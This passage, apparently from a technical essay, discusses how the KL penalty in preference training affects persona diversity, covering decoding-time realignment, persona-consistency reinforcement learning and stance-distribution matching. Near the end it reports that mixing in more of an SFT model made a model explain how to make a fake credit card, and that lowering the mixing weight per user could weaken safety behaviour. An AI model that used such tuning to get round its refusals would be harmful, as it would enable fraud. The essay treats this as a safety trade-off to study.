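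The effect on reward is easier to predict. If rewards are normally distributed, doubling β halves the average reward gained. In the ship's captain example where the assistant's replies earn 0.4 more, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the captain's share from 64% to 93% and lowers the average reward from 0.74 to 0.63. A user who asked for the captain loses nothing, but the same β also applies to requests for summaries and recipes, where the lost reward may represent real quality. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that a summarization model trained at β = 0.1 was already too close to its reference model, and that a weaker penalty produced summaries that a judge model preferred. For this reason, Dierking and colleagues object to simply reducing optimization pressure, which they call "discarding the good with the bad".

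A larger β also cannot improve on the reference model. If SFT has already cut the captain's share to 70% and the reward favours the assistant, no value of β will raise that share above 70%.

### Changing the penalty after training

Testing many values of β normally means training a model for each one. Liu and colleagues found a way to approximate the results using only the reference model and one trained model.

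At the optimum, dividing the trained model's probability for a reply by the reference model's gives exp(reward/β), up to a constant, without using the reward model. Raising that ratio to the power λ gives exp(λ · reward/β), which is the factor for a penalty weight of β/λ. The optimum at the new weight is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_trained(y|x)^λ

A λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the trained model. A λ of 0.5 doubles the penalty weight β, and a λ of 2 halves it. For two characters, the new log odds are λ times the trained model's plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's. The captain's log odds are 4.6 in the reference model and 0.6 after training at β = 0.1. With λ = 0.5 they are 2.6, or a 93% share, the same as training at β = 0.2 would give.

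Calculating this over every possible reply is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. Their method, decoding-time realignment, runs both models on the text so far, mixes their raw scores for the next token in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, and samples from the result. It gives the right odds between characters if reward depends only on the character and the first word reveals who is speaking, but is only approximate if the voice emerges gradually.

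The approximation worked well in tests. In one, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell within a set range, and realigned models produced nearly the same spread of lengths as models retrained at each penalty strength β. In another, models were trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with β ranging from 0.2 to 0.01. A judge model generally rated the realigned and retrained models similarly, even at the weaker penalties, where the method has to extrapolate beyond the trained model. The method runs two models, which doubles the time and memory needed to write a reply. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but gives worse results.

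No published study appears to have used decoding-time realignment to measure how well a model keeps to a persona. It would be an easy first experiment, since many open models have public checkpoints from before and after preference training. A researcher could give both models the captain prompt, vary λ, and measure how often the captain speaks and how gruff he is. But the formula is valid only if training reached its optimum. If gradient ascent had widened the odds between two equally rewarded characters, realignment would count the change as an effect of reward and give the wrong odds for other values of β. The researcher would still need to retrain a few models to check the results.

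Liu and colleagues note that a base model can also serve as the reference. Mixing with it isn't equivalent to changing β, but it could recover characters that SFT made rare. Suppose the captain's share is 99% in the base model, 70% after SFT and 4% after RLHF. An equal mixture of the final model and the SFT model gives him 24%, while one with the base model gives him 67%.

In related work, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that base models predicted human dialogue more accurately than instruction-tuned models playing personas, and kept more of its variety. But the base models could wander off the subject or lose track of the person's state of mind in long conversations. Pairing a base model with an instruction-tuned supervisor gave the best overall accuracy and variety.

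Other methods of this kind have different aims. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines a base model with a post-trained one, token by token, to recover variety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the weights of two such models to improve how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) targets personas and reports better role-play without fine-tuning. The method adjusts the model's predictions according to how much each part of the persona matters in the current scene, so its success doesn't show what changing the KL penalty would do.

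### Rewarding the assigned character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues instead changed the reward when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play people in conversation with another model. They say RLHF makes models too cheerful to play someone depressed or disagreeable, and describe simulated patients who recover from depression after a single turn.

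The model played three kinds of role. In open-ended conversation, it played someone with a life story and a set of traits. In the education task, it played a student with one of 27 learning styles, who was supposed to keep that style however the teacher taught. In the mental health task, it played a patient with one of 100 conditions, whose symptoms were supposed to persist despite a therapist's advice and sympathy.

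Abdulhai and colleagues defined three measures, all scored by a larger Llama model acting as judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's lines that fit the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share that contradict nothing the character said earlier.
- Q&A consistency tests whether the dialogue supports the same answers to questions about the character as the description does.

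The second measure can miss a lost persona, because a patient who suddenly becomes cheerful and stays that way contradicts few of the later lines. The first measure served as the reward, and on it the judge agreed with human raters 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the task.

The team first trained the model on example dialogues by SFT, then continued with either PPO or KTO, which learns from replies labelled good or bad. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

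| Role | Original model | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Student | 82% | 83% | 59% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 56% | 34% | 90% |

SFT produced nearly all of the gain for the chat partner, but PPO raised consistency by a further 17 points for the student and 34 points for the patient. The patient's consistency still fell in longer conversations, from 95% in dialogues of 10 utterances to 88% in dialogues of 60, but the original model's fell more, from 74% to 57%.

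These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning by itself strengthens the assistant persona. The starting model was already an assistant, and it was trained with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Further optimization with a different reward moved the model away from the assistant's usual manner, as the formula for the optimum predicts when in-character replies score higher. The experiment compared training methods, not penalty weights, so it doesn't show whether a smaller β would have strengthened the effect.

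Preference training can help in the same way. *PersonaArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of replies to the same role-play prompt, with the better performance marked as preferred. SFT had already raised the model's role-play scores by about 22% over the original, and DPO on just 665 pairs brought the gain to about 28%. But a suitable signal isn't always enough. KTO did poorly with the student and patient even though its labels came from the same consistency scores that PPO used.

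The training by Abdulhai and colleagues apparently taught the model to play a patient while leaving its ordinary instruction-following almost unchanged. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies to everyday requests, the PPO model won 21.8% of comparisons and the original model won 22.9%.

However, the main test used the same measure as the reward, and its conversations drew on the existing set of personas. The test doesn't show whether a model trained to play patients would also be better at playing ship's captains. Consistency can also make a character rigid. One persona is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends, and the judge marks the line as inconsistent. A real client might well open up at that point. Abdulhai and colleagues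 acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes like this one. In a separate check of conversation quality, their patient scored only 40% for adaptivity.

### Holding the mix near a target

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, leaves the reward alone and adds a second penalty to the objective. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives for prompts where several are reasonable, and training penalizes departures from it:

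E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − γ · KL( p ‖ q )

Here p is the mix of perspectives in the trained model's replies to a prompt, q is the target mix, and γ is the weight of the new penalty. The theory assumes that each reply expresses exactly one perspective. A perspective could be a position on a value or, by extension, a character.

The first two terms equal a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the ordinary RLHF optimum. That divergence splits into two parts:

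KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(p ‖ p*) + Σ p(s) · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

The first part compares the mix of perspectives with p*, the mix under ordinary RLHF. The second compares the replies within each perspective s. The new penalty depends only on the mix, so the best choice is to leave the replies within each perspective exactly as they are under ordinary RLHF, which is the first main result.

What remains is to choose the mix that minimizes β · KL(p ‖ p*) + γ · KL(p ‖ q). Writing out both divergences and collecting terms gives

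p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(β/(β+γ)) · q(s)^(γ/(β+γ))

This is a compromise between the mix that RLHF would produce and the target, and a larger γ moves it toward the target. For two characters with fixed rewards, the log odds are

( β · reference log odds + reward gap + γ · target log odds ) / ( β + γ )

Under ordinary RLHF, the reward gap is divided by β alone, so its effect grows without limit as β approaches zero. Here the divisor never falls below γ. As the KL penalty vanishes, the log odds approach the target log odds plus the reward gap divided by γ, which is finite, so both characters keep some probability. (If rewards vary within a character, the gap in this limit is between the two characters' best replies.)

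Suppose the reference model uses the assistant's voice half the time on a neutral prompt, and the developer wants a default of 80% assistant and 20% other voices. The assistant's replies receive 0.1 more reward than replies in other voices. The table gives the share of the other voices.

| β | Ordinary RLHF | With γ = 0.1 | With γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 10% | 19% |
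| 0.001 | almost 0% | 9% | 18% |

At β = 0.01, keeping the other voices by matching the 80/20 target exactly would lower the ordinary RLHF objective by only about 0.015 points.

However, the method guarantees the other voices only a positive probability, which can be tiny. With a reward gap of 1 and γ = 0.1, they would end up with about 0.001% of the replies. The method also doesn't protect how a character speaks, so a captain could keep his full share of the replies and still become as polite as the assistant.

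In principle, the second penalty can also restore a character that SFT made rare, which a larger β cannot do. The reference model's odds drop out of the formula as β approaches zero, so the character can return to its target share. In practice, training can only reinforce replies that the model samples, so a character that almost never appears would probably stay lost.

In the implementation, one judge model identifies the prompts that involve a chosen value, and another rates eight replies to each on a seven-point scale. A reply receives a bonus if its position on the scale is rarer than the target requires and a deduction if it is too common. Estimating the mix for every prompt separately would take too many samples, so the implementation departs from the theory and pools recent ratings across prompts. A model could therefore meet the target by answering every question one-sidedly, as long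 as its answers to different questions lean different ways.

Dierking and colleagues tried this in two settings. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 SFT model and used β = 0.01 and γ = 1. In each, the reward favoured one side of one value, and the target applied to a second value.

In the first setting, the reward favoured achievement and competition, and the model's default probability of taking that side rose from 43% to 97%. The target was a spread of views on hierarchy, and the divergence from it fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second setting, the reward favoured enjoyment over restraint, and the default probability of taking that side rose from 82% to 91%. The divergence from the target on individualism and collectivism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because neutral answers became rarer. Many of the questions involved both values, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

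These results are encouraging but preliminary. The reported comparison is with the starting model, not with a run that left out the second penalty. More importantly, the reward and target mostly concerned different values, whereas characters disappear when the reward favours one of the voices the target is supposed to protect. The second setting came closer to this case, and the target was harder to reach there. Dierking and colleagues didn't test steerability in either run, and they say the method doesn't guarantee it.

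### How strong should the default be?

People who favour a strong default want a model to behave predictably when it knows little about the user. Dierking and colleagues partly agree. They describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which makes desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare, and they consider a narrow default a useful fallback when context is missing. The safety argument for a strong default relies on results like those of Lu and colleagues, who used activation capping to keep models near the default and made them more resistant to harmful personas.

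Dierking and colleagues argue that where people reasonably want different answers, a model that can't be steered serves only those who already agree with its default. They also see steerability as a foundation for alignment. If a model could follow any perspective perfectly, personalizing it would only require knowing what the user wants, and making it obey a developer's specification would only require identifying the relevant rule. On this view, a developer who trains away steerability also loses some control over the model. Abdulhai and colleagues have a more practical reason to want steerability, since a simulated patient who becomes cheerful after one kind remark is of little use for training a therapist.

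Keeping a default and preserving other characters conflict most when a single setting controls both. Liu and colleagues asked mixtures of an SFT model and its DPO-trained version how to make a fake credit card. The SFT model alone gave instructions. With λ, the DPO-trained model's weight in the mixture, at 1/6, the response said it didn't condone crime and then gave a general overview. The fully trained model advised strongly against the idea. They suggest adjusting λ for individual users or tasks, but a service that lowered it to improve a character, such as a captain, could also make the model more willing to explain card fraud.

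Training a model directly on playing characters can avoid some of this conflict. A reward can favour a faithful portrayal of a captain while still penalizing harmful instructions, whichever persona gives them. Villains are harder, because a convincing villain has to lie and threaten, and a reward model that penalizes those lines will make the portrayal less faithful. Developers would need to score what a reply enables a user to do separately from what the character says within the story.
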